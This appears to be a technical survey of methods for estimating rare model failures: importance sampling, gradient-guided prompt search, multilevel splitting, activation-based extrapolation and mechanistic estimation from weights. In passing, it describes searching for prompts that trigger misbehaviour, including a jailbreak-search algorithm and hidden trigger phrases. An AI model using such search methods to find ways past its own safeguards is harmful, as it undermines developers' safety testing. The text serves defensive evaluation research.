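Extrapolation can't account for dangerous prompts that are missing from the sample, so a tester may prefer to search for them. Red teams, whose job is to make a model misbehave, often find such prompts, but a collection of successful attacks doesn't show how often similar prompts would occur under D. Importance sampling uses this kind of search to estimate μ. The tester draws prompts from a distribution in which the behaviour is more common, then scales down each hit to correct for the change in distribution.

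### How the reweighting works

Let h(x) be 1 if prompt x leads to the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, so that μ = Σ_x D(x) · h(x). Choose another distribution over prompts, q, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

μ = Σ_x q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

This is an average over prompts drawn from q, so the tester can draw n prompts from q and compute

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ_i h(x_i) · D(x_i)/q(x_i)

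A hit on a prompt that is a thousand times more likely under q than under D counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives nonzero probability to every prompt that contributes to μ.

Suppose that prompts are three words long, that each word is equally likely to be any of 1,000, and that the model misbehaves only on "blue copper lantern". Then μ is 10⁻⁹, and direct sampling needs about 10¹¹ draws for a relative standard error of 10%. A tester who suspects these words could use a q that picks each one in its position half the time. On average, one draw in eight is then a hit with a weight of 10⁻⁹/0.125 = 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the expected value of the estimate is still 10⁻⁹. About 700 draws are enough for the same 10% error. If the tester had guessed only two of the words and drawn the third uniformly, about 400,000 draws would be needed.

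The best possible q is D restricted to the prompts that cause the behaviour:

q*(x) = D(x) · h(x) / μ

Every draw from q* is a hit with a weight of exactly μ, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives μ. But writing down q* requires knowing μ and which prompts cause the behaviour. Practical methods try to approximate q* without knowing either.

The estimate can be very misleading if q favours only some of the bad prompts. Suppose the model also misbehaves on "seven quiet harbours", which doubles μ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. The tester's q still favours only the first phrase, and 700 draws have about a one-in-11-million chance of including the second. The estimate will almost always be near 10⁻⁹, half the true value, with a reported error of 10%. If a sample did include the second phrase, that one hit would have a weight of about 8 and would make the estimate several million times too high.

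Importance sampling needs the ratio D(x)/q(x) for every hit. If one language model defines D and another, with distribution q, writes the attack prompts, the chain rule gives both probabilities exactly. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if these ratios can be computed. Reweighting also works for sampled replies to a fixed prompt. Most methods for that problem build or train a distribution that favours the rare replies, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

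Long texts make the weights unstable, because the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Yang and colleagues warn that modest mismatches at each token can produce extremely uneven weights. If q differed from D by a factor of 1.3 in either direction at each of 26 tokens, the weights could range from about 1/900 to 900, and a few hits could dominate the estimate.

### Two search methods

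Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Their eight input distributions ranged from hexadecimal strings to English words. For each model and distribution, they randomly chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each search roughly 2¹⁶ model calls. With the hexadecimal prompts, only 159 tokens qualified on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one, so they used all of them. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and tested the other four only after the methods were final. The results were similar.

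Both search methods use gradients. A single backward pass estimates how much the target token's logit would change if the token at a given position were replaced with any other token in the vocabulary. These estimates are linear approximations, so they can be badly wrong for large changes.

**Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** keeps the positions independent and adjusts how often each token appears in each one:

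1. Start with q equal to D.
2. Draw 256 prompts from q, run the model on them, and calculate the reweighted share of hits.
3. Use the gradients, averaged over these prompts, to score every token at every position by how much it seems to raise the target's logit.
4. Average the scores with those from earlier batches, giving recent batches more weight.
5. Multiply each token's probability under D by exp(score/T), rescale the results to add up to one, and use them as the new q.
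6. Repeat from step 2 until there have been 256 batches, then average their estimates.

The temperature T here controls only the search, not how the model samples its output. At T = 1, a token that scores 2 points higher than another has its probability relative to that token multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. A low T concentrates the search on the most promising tokens and makes it more likely to miss the rest.

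ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Because q samples each position independently, it can favour one particular matching pair but not matching pairs in general.

**Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** scores the whole prompt, using the target's actual logit:

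q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(z_t(x)/T)

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because the total needed to make it add up to one is a sum over all prompts. MHIS uses a random walk that visits prompts in the right proportions in the long run:

1. Start from a prompt drawn from D.
2. Pick a random position and compute the gradient there.
3. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that are common under D and that the gradient suggests would raise the target's logit.
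4. Run the model on the edited prompt. Accept or reject the edit at random, with a probability (the Metropolis–Hastings rule) that corrects for the bias in how the replacement was chosen.
5. Repeat, discarding the early steps and reweighting the hits in the later ones.

The proposal in steps 2 and 3 comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048. The estimate therefore used 65,536 samples, but the walks drew 98,304 in total, 50% more than the nominal budget.

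The weight of a hit is Z · exp(−z_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(z_t(x)/T) over D. MHIS estimates Z from the same walk, so its estimates are only approximately correct on average. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error comes from other steps.

They tuned T separately for each method, model and distribution, trying nine values from 0.2 to 5 on 100 tokens with higher probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Testers could do the same in practice, because measuring probabilities in that range by direct sampling takes little compute.

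### How the methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss:

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate, so being off by a given factor matters as much for the rarest tokens as for more common ones. It penalizes underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high.

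An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and many of the estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate v with a·v^c + b, which turns every zero into b. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimize the loss. They scored each token with a fit to the other tokens, so that overfitting would not lower the loss.

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. QLD and GLD extrapolate from the model's activations and logits without searching for prompts. The last row shows the loss from using the best single guess for all tokens. It replaces direct sampling, which would produce almost no hits on this budget.

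| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both search methods beat QLD, which beat GLD, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model, the two search methods nearly tied on the two-layer model, and MHIS was clearly better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think the ranking changed because larger models are less like linear functions of their input and depend more on interactions between tokens.

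The averages hide large differences between distributions. These are the losses of the two search methods on the four-layer model:

| Prompts | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Capitalized word pieces from Python code | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Python code tokens, ending with a colon | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Python code tokens, starting with "if" | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters | 2.05 | 1.30 |
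| English words | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish words and word pieces | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| A repeated pattern, "A for … R for … C for …" | 2.30 | 0.55 |

MHIS did far better on the repeated pattern but worse on three of the eight distributions. On the Spanish prompts it did worse than even QLD, which had a loss of 1.77.

Even the better method was not very accurate. On the four-layer model, the squared errors Wu and Hilton measured on a logarithmic scale correspond to a typical error of about a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS and 14 for the best constant estimate. These figures include a correction fitted to the true probabilities, so someone who doesn't know those probabilities should expect larger errors.

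The comparison with direct sampling also assumes that the tester cares about a single token. ITGIS and MHIS need a separate search for each target, so 256 targets take at least 16.8 million model calls. The same number of random draws, shared between all the targets, would produce about 168 hits for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵, 17 for one at 10⁻⁶, and almost certainly none for one at 10⁻⁹.

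### When the search finds nothing

If none of the n prompts drawn from q causes the behaviour, the estimate is zero regardless of the weights, whether the behaviour is impossible or the search failed. For this reason, Wu and Hilton describe importance sampling as at least as hard as finding the inputs needed for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the prompts that make it fail.

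When Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark in 2026, ITGIS and MHIS often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, and their estimates collapsed to zero. Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted correction because it relies on true probabilities, which are what a tester is trying to find out. They propose a loss that needs no such repair. For an estimate v, it is

∫ (t − μ) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = μ to t = v

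With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε makes the penalty for an estimate of zero large but finite, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates. These changes make failed searches easier to score fairly, but they can't improve the estimates from those searches.

Larger models seem to make the search harder. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues sped up MHIS with a quick gradient test that discards poor edits before the model runs on them. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with comparable accuracy. But on GPT-2, the estimates from both versions differed significantly from the true probabilities. They suspect that the estimates were too low because the walk rarely reached the prompts that mattered within 2¹⁶ calls.

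A failed search can also give the tester less information than a failed random test. After n draws from D with no hits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on μ. After n draws from q with no hits, it gives the same bound on the probability of a hit under q, but prompts that are rare under q could be far more common under D. Defensive sampling addresses this by drawing a fixed share λ of the prompts from D itself. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so zero hits imply that μ is below about 3/(λn). With λ = 0.1 and 65,536 draws, the bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the bound from direct sampling.

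### Learning where a model fails

Search is much easier if failures cluster around features that are easy to describe. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found such clusters in school maths problems. They wrote nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 possible versions, and treated all versions of a template as equally likely. A model answered each problem K times, and they counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

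In a problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, came from versions in which 2/7 of some balls were blue. In one version, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a problem about fruit harvests, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved fields of 35 hectares or square yards, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trouble with a recipe that mixed teaspoons of sugar and cups of water. When the ratio included a single cup, the model tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.

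Kim and colleagues find these clusters with the cross-entropy method. It starts with q equal to D, draws a batch of problems and keeps the failures. It then counts how often each value of each blank occurs among them, weighting each failure by D(x)/q(x), and shifts q a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, it mixes q with D as in defensive sampling and computes the importance-sampling estimate. Because q treats the blanks as independent, the method has the same weakness as ITGIS when a failure depends on a combination of values.

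The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the harvest problem with 16 votes per answer, but this was an outlier. Among the 17 model-template pairs with measurable failures at the highest number of votes, the median saving was a factor of 4.6 and the second-largest was 17. On the harvest problem, the saving was only a factor of 1.06 with four votes and 2.75 with eight. More votes remove occasional slips and leave the mistakes a model makes consistently, which are easier to locate. Where failures were common and spread out, as on a popcorn problem that Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, there was no saving.

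The estimates show differences between the models that an ordinary accuracy score would not show clearly. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time with 16 votes, but Qwen failed 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.033% for Gemini and 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but the lowest rate Kim and colleagues measured was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Where they saw no failures, they could report only an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. That bound may be too low, because it treats a million draws as independent when they came from a store of 16 to 40 saved answers per problem. The templates are small enough to test exhaustively, so the researchers could check their estimates, but the savings would be more valuable for sets of problems too large to list.

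This version of the cross-entropy method updates q only when a batch contains a failure. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, ten batches of 100,000 problems would together have only a 0.1% chance of containing a failure, so the method would almost always amount to direct sampling.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Splitting can work without any failures at the start, provided that near misses are recognizable. It needs a score s(x) that rises as the model gets closer to the target behaviour. For a single target token, the score could be the gap between its logit and the highest other logit, which reaches zero when the token becomes the model's top choice. With thresholds L_1 < L_2 < … < L_m, where reaching L_m means that the behaviour occurs, the target probability is a product of larger ones:

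μ = Pr(s ≥ L_1) · Pr(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) · … · Pr(s ≥ L_m | s ≥ L_{m−1})

If every factor is 0.1, nine of them make 10⁻⁹. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from D, and set L_1 so that the 100 highest-scoring prompts reach it.
2. Keep those 100 and make small random changes to them, rejecting any change that takes the score below L_1. The Metropolis–Hastings rule keeps the prompts in proportion to D.
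3. Once there are 1,000 prompts again, set L_2 so that the best 100 reach it.
4. Continue until 100 of the 1,000 prompts show the target behaviour, which in this example happens at the ninth threshold.

The first set takes 1,000 model runs and each of the eight refills takes 900, for a total of 8,200. If the prompts in each set were independent, each factor would have a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and the product about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion draws to reach the same relative error.

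Real errors are larger because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from. Systematic errors also multiply. If each of the nine factors were 20% too high, the final estimate would be 1.2⁹, or about five, times the true value.

Splitting doesn't require the ratio D(x)/q(x), but the tester must still be able to draw from D and compare a prompt's probability before and after a change. Parulekar and Liu note that researchers used splitting in 2019 to test the robustness of image classifiers. Images suit the method because one can change a pixel's brightness slightly, whereas replacing a word can change the meaning of the whole prompt.

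### RARETRAP

Eshra and colleagues get around the problem of small changes by constructing prompts from continuous numbers. Their framework, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small surrogate model, where each token in the vocabulary has its own location. RARETRAP replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting prompt to the model under test. A small change in the 200 numbers usually alters only some of the tokens. The tester needs nothing from the tested model except its replies.

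The researchers looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and for replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both behaviours have a natural score. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the fourth set of prompts reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 model runs. The same number of direct draws would have produced about one. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 runs.

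The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only to behaviours with a measured frequency of 10% or more, because RARETRAP first tries 200 random prompts and stops without splitting if at least 20 of them show the behaviour. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on ten open-weight models. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations, and the lowest estimate among them was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. In four settings, Eshra and colleagues also used direct sampling, and the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no accuracy claims for much rarer behaviours.

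The probabilities depend heavily on the artificial prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced an overlong reply to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own embeddings, but to only 0.9% of those built from the embeddings of a small Qwen model. In the Claude tests, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviours occur in deployment.

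Splitting stops working when the score no longer tracks progress towards the behaviour. In one RARETRAP test, on Qwen3-14B with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the first two length thresholds were both 275 tokens, so a round of selection made no progress. Eshra and colleagues report no probability for that test, and they warn that tied scores can bias the estimates.

A trigger phrase such as "blue copper lantern" can make the scores useless in every round. If each correct word raised the score a little, splitting could find the phrase one word at a time, in three stages that each have a probability of about one in 1,000. But if the model behaves normally until all three words are present, the highest-scoring prompts are no closer to the phrase than any others, so the search is no better than guessing.

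## What the model's weights and activations can add

A model that misbehaves only on "blue copper lantern" must have something in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, that responds to the phrase. A tester who only samples can't use this. The proof that detecting a behaviour takes about 1/μ draws used two models, A and B, that give identical results on every prompt outside a rare set. Their weights must differ somewhere, so the proof doesn't apply to a tester who reads the weights.

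In easy cases, reading the weights saves an enormous amount of work. Suppose a network's input is 30 random bits, and it misbehaves whenever this neuron is above zero:

ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_30 − 29)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron's output is above zero only if all 30 bits are 1, so μ is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Direct sampling would need over a billion runs for a 63% chance of at least one hit, but μ can be calculated from the weights without any runs.

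### The worst case

The same components can also make μ extremely hard to compute. If a and b are bits, a network can calculate the three basic operations of logic:

- "not a" is 1 − a
- "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1)
- "a or b" is a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)

Any logical formula can be turned into a network of about the same size that outputs 1 when the formula is true. If the input is n random bits, μ is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. Deciding whether μ is above zero means deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard. Computing μ exactly means counting the solutions, which is #P-hard. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proved #P-hardness for the general problem of finding how often a network has a given property.

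A small additive error is much easier to guarantee than a small relative error. For any network, about 18,400 random draws are enough to estimate μ to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But that estimate will be close to zero whether the formula has no solutions or a trillion solutions among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The hardness results concern relative error, which is what matters for rare behaviours.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) counts a network's unsafe inputs exactly by repeatedly calling a program that can prove whether a region of inputs contains any. This quickly becomes infeasible for real problems, so the paper also gives an approximate count with probabilistic bounds. The 2019 work also gives approximate counts, and its implementation covers only binarized networks, a restricted type that can be translated into logical formulas.

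These results describe the hardest networks that anyone could construct. Training might produce networks that are much easier to analyze, although nothing guarantees it.

### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Importance sampling depends on finding prompts that cause the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is infeasible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string. The hash is designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so a search will return an estimate of zero. But if we treat the hash as random, we can still estimate the probability of each possible output well, at 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

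That figure is a best guess when we know nothing else about the output. If D contained only a billion equally likely prompts, nearly every hash would have a true probability of exactly zero, and each of the few that occurred would have a probability of at least 10⁻⁹. The same kind of guess is much more accurate for a broader property, such as a hash starting with 20 zero bits. About 954 of the billion prompts should have such a hash, and if the hashes behave like random numbers, the actual count will typically be within about 3% of that.

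Knowing how a behaviour comes about can also reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. A tester can estimate it by measuring each condition separately and multiplying the results, which takes about three million samples instead of the 10¹⁸ needed to see one catastrophe. This is the bare minimum, since it gives an average of only one hit per condition. Measuring each condition's probability to within 10% would take about 100 million samples, and the product would then have an error of about 17%.

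The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If one prompt in a billion triggered all three for some shared reason, μ would be 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would almost certainly not include such a prompt. Engineers faced the same problem when they assumed that separately written versions of a flight program would fail independently. The Alignment Research Center proposes to establish independence from the model's structure, but nobody can yet do this for a language model.

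### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies an independence assumption to a model's activations. It uses the last set of activations before the logits, a list of 512 numbers in the models they tested. The logits are linear functions of these numbers, so the activations determine which token comes first. QLD works as follows:

1. Draw n prompts from D, run the model on each, and record the activations. Wu and Hilton used n = 65,536.
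2. Whiten the activations. This means shifting, stretching and rotating them so that every coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the point closest to the origin at which the target token would have the highest logit, and call its direction d. If the whitened activations followed a normal distribution, this would be the likeliest way for the target to win.
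4. Split each prompt's whitened activations into a part a, which lies along d, and a part b, which contains everything else. Because of the whitening, a and b are uncorrelated.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different prompts. This gives n² synthetic activations, or about 4.3 billion.
6. Calculate the share of these for which the target token has the highest logit.

For a given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the last step doesn't require checking billions of pairs. The program sorts the a's once and looks up how many fall into each interval. Nearly all the computing time therefore goes into the original 65,536 model runs.

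To see what the recombination adds, suppose a and b are single numbers with independent standard normal distributions, and the model outputs the target when a + b is above 8. The probability of this is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so 65,536 prompts have only a 0.05% chance of including a hit. But the sample will probably contain one prompt with an a of about 4 and another with a b of about 4. QLD combines such values and finds about 33 hits on average among its synthetic activations. The estimate is less precise than one based on 33 independent hits, because the same few extreme values appear in many of them.

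How many samples QLD saves depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the rare output. With an even split, it needs roughly μ^(−1/2) samples to get a hit reliably, which is 10,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁸. In Wu and Hilton's example of an uneven split, where b counts twice as much as a, it needs about μ^(−5/9), or 28,000. If only a matters, recombining the parts doesn't help, and QLD needs the full 100 million.

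QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. Suppose b always equals either a or −a, with the sign decided by a coin flip. The correlation is zero, but extreme values of a and b always occur together. The true probability that a + b is above 8 becomes 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 2,000 times what QLD would estimate. QLD can also overestimate. If high values of a occurred only with low values of b, QLD would still combine high values of both and count hits that no prompt could produce.

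The independence assumption seems to limit QLD in practice. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the search methods. The extra samples would have removed the error from an uneven split, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

Their other method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a simple baseline. It measures the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit on each prompt, treats that gap as roughly normally distributed, and uses its mean and standard deviation to estimate how often the gap would close. The estimate for each target relies on only these two numbers, which may have little to do with the shape of the far tail.

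On the four-layer model, QLD's estimates were typically off by a factor of about 9 and GLD's by about 12. Both were less accurate than the better search method but more accurate than a constant guess. QLD's advantage over the best constant also varied greatly between input distributions. On this model, its loss was 1.57 on English words, compared with 2.70 for the constant, but 2.43 on hexadecimal strings, compared with 2.48.

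The comparison is unfair to QLD in one respect, since QLD used a single set of model runs for all 256 target tokens instead of a separate search for each. Wu and Hilton give another reason to keep working on such methods. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of harmful behavior. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but an estimate based on activations might let developers reduce failures for which they can't find any examples.

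### Splitting in activation space

Splitting needs small changes that bring an input closer to the target behaviour, which are awkward to make with words. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu got around this by changing the activations instead of the prompt. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), also starts by whitening the last layer's activations for a sample of prompts. It then fits each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme values more likely than under a normal distribution.

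The splitting then proceeds in stages, as it does with prompts. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. At each stage, GA-AMLS copies the surviving activations and moves the copies in small random steps that drift towards values common under the fitted distribution.

This requires no backward passes through the full model and no calculation of D(x), but it takes more computation than QLD because the stages have to run one after another for every target. The choice of distribution also matters. In the tuning experiments, versions that used a normal distribution typically had about five times the loss of otherwise identical versions that used the Student-t.

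GA-AMLS still has the independence problem, because its fitted distribution treats the whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that this distribution can miss combinations of extreme values. They trace some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal prompts, to a mismatch between the fitted tails and the real ones. GA-AMLS may also count activations that no text could produce, since not every list of 512 numbers corresponds to a prompt. QLD has the same weakness.

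Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS has less bias, but its errors vary more from token to token. Which method does better depends on α, which sets how heavily Parulekar and Liu's loss penalizes underestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high, and above 1.5 it penalizes the low estimate more.

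Two invented methods show why the ranking can change. One is always ten times too high. The other is five times too high for half the tokens and five times too low for the rest. These are their average losses, scaled so that only the ratio between the estimate and the truth matters:

| Method | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Five times too high or too low | 1.37 | 1.60 |

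The second method is closer to the truth every time, but it scores worse at α = 2 because its underestimates incur such large penalties. The real results followed the same pattern. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS.

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer QLD's overestimates, since an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous model. Someone choosing which possible failures to investigate first may prefer GA-AMLS, because false alarms waste effort. But relying on QLD for safety only works if it consistently overestimates, and its bias comes from an assumption that could make it underestimate on another model.

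The penalty for a failed search also depends on α. With Parulekar and Liu's settings, an estimate of zero for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ incurs a penalty of about 30 at α = 1.5 and about 3,000 at α = 2. They tested GA-AMLS on the same small models and single-token targets as Wu and Hilton, and have not tested it on anything close to a current language model.

### The matching sampling principle

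QLD and GA-AMLS still run the model on a sample of prompts and then extrapolate from the activations. Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pursued the more ambitious goal of calculating how often a model does something by working through its weights. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume that behaviour one hasn't seen resembles behaviour one has seen.

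Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the rough argument still applies to the untested inputs and there is no reason to expect them to behave like the tested ones. If the network does always output 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why.

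The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a suitable explanation always exists. Roughly, it states that for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that, given the weights and a short explanation of their structure, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. If sampling uses N runs, the estimator's squared error should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ Var(output) / N

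The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a human. Under the version stated so far, it could contain the answer. The full version therefore gives the network a randomly chosen context as well, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over contexts. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list the answer for each one.

Matching sampling by this measure would not be enough for rare behaviours. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the right-hand side is about μ/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of μ², so it would satisfy the inequality whenever μ is below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center aims only to match sampling because some networks are partly random, and checking inputs one by one may be the best method for those. It hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better on highly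 structured networks, such as trained ones.

Wu and Hilton's models output a target token only when its logit exceeds all 48,261 others. Each of these comparisons confines the activations to one half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported some early results, including a mechanistic method that competes with sampling at estimating how much space several half-spaces have in common when their directions are random. The center had no such method for half-spaces produced by training.

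### Networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is also for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU to each result. The networks had random, untrained weights and took independent standard normal numbers as inputs.

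For a single neuron, the calculation is easy and doesn't require running the network. If the neuron's value z is a weighted sum of the inputs, z has a normal distribution whose variance is the sum of the squared weights. If that sum is 0.5, the probability that z is above 3 is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

ReLU makes the next step harder, because its outputs are not normally distributed. A neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of these outputs, so its value is roughly normal again, but small deviations remain, and they matter most in the tails. Wu and colleagues keep track of them with cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of numbers are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The method, called cumulant propagation, has four steps:

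1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate how the multiplication changes the cumulants.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function with polynomials and use these to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the end, read off the mean of the output. If the last function returns 1 when z is above 3 and 0 otherwise, this mean is the probability of that event.

Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error target, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but experiments with ReLU gave similar results. For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about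 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, sampling did better than the most detailed version tested.

The rare-event tests used networks with four hidden layers and measured how often a final value exceeded 3. The method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Direct sampling with that many draws would be nearly useless for probabilities much below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, the method had a relative error of under 30%. Direct sampling would need about 6.3 million draws for that accuracy, over 1,000 times as many. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695.

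The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* claims only that the method "sometimes" achieves this accuracy. It adds that the current program often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it needs fewer arithmetic operations, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize it.

This success depends on random weights, which keep most activations close to a normal distribution, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all. A trigger phrase would probably make some of them important, because the model's behaviour changes only when several words appear together.

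### Trained networks

In early 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks, each with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks it describes in detail take a list of random numbers and pick out the second largest. The researchers tried to calculate each network's accuracy from its weights.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its output is made up of a few linear pieces, and in most of them the weights guarantee the right answer. In the remaining pieces, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the two inputs are almost identical. A geometric calculation from the weights puts the error rate at about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to measure the rate to within 10%.

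A network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its neurons do. One, for example, approximately tracks the largest of the numbers before the latest one. They used these ideas to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't turn what they had learned into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy as good as the one from sampling.

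At 95.3% accuracy, correct outputs aren't rare, and 10,000 random inputs would measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The mechanistic method failed to match that precision on a network millions of times smaller than a typical language model. The Alignment Research Center wrote that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and set it as a public challenge. In June 2026, one of its researchers wrote that the organization still had no nontrivial example that it fully understood of using a network's structure to improve an estimate.

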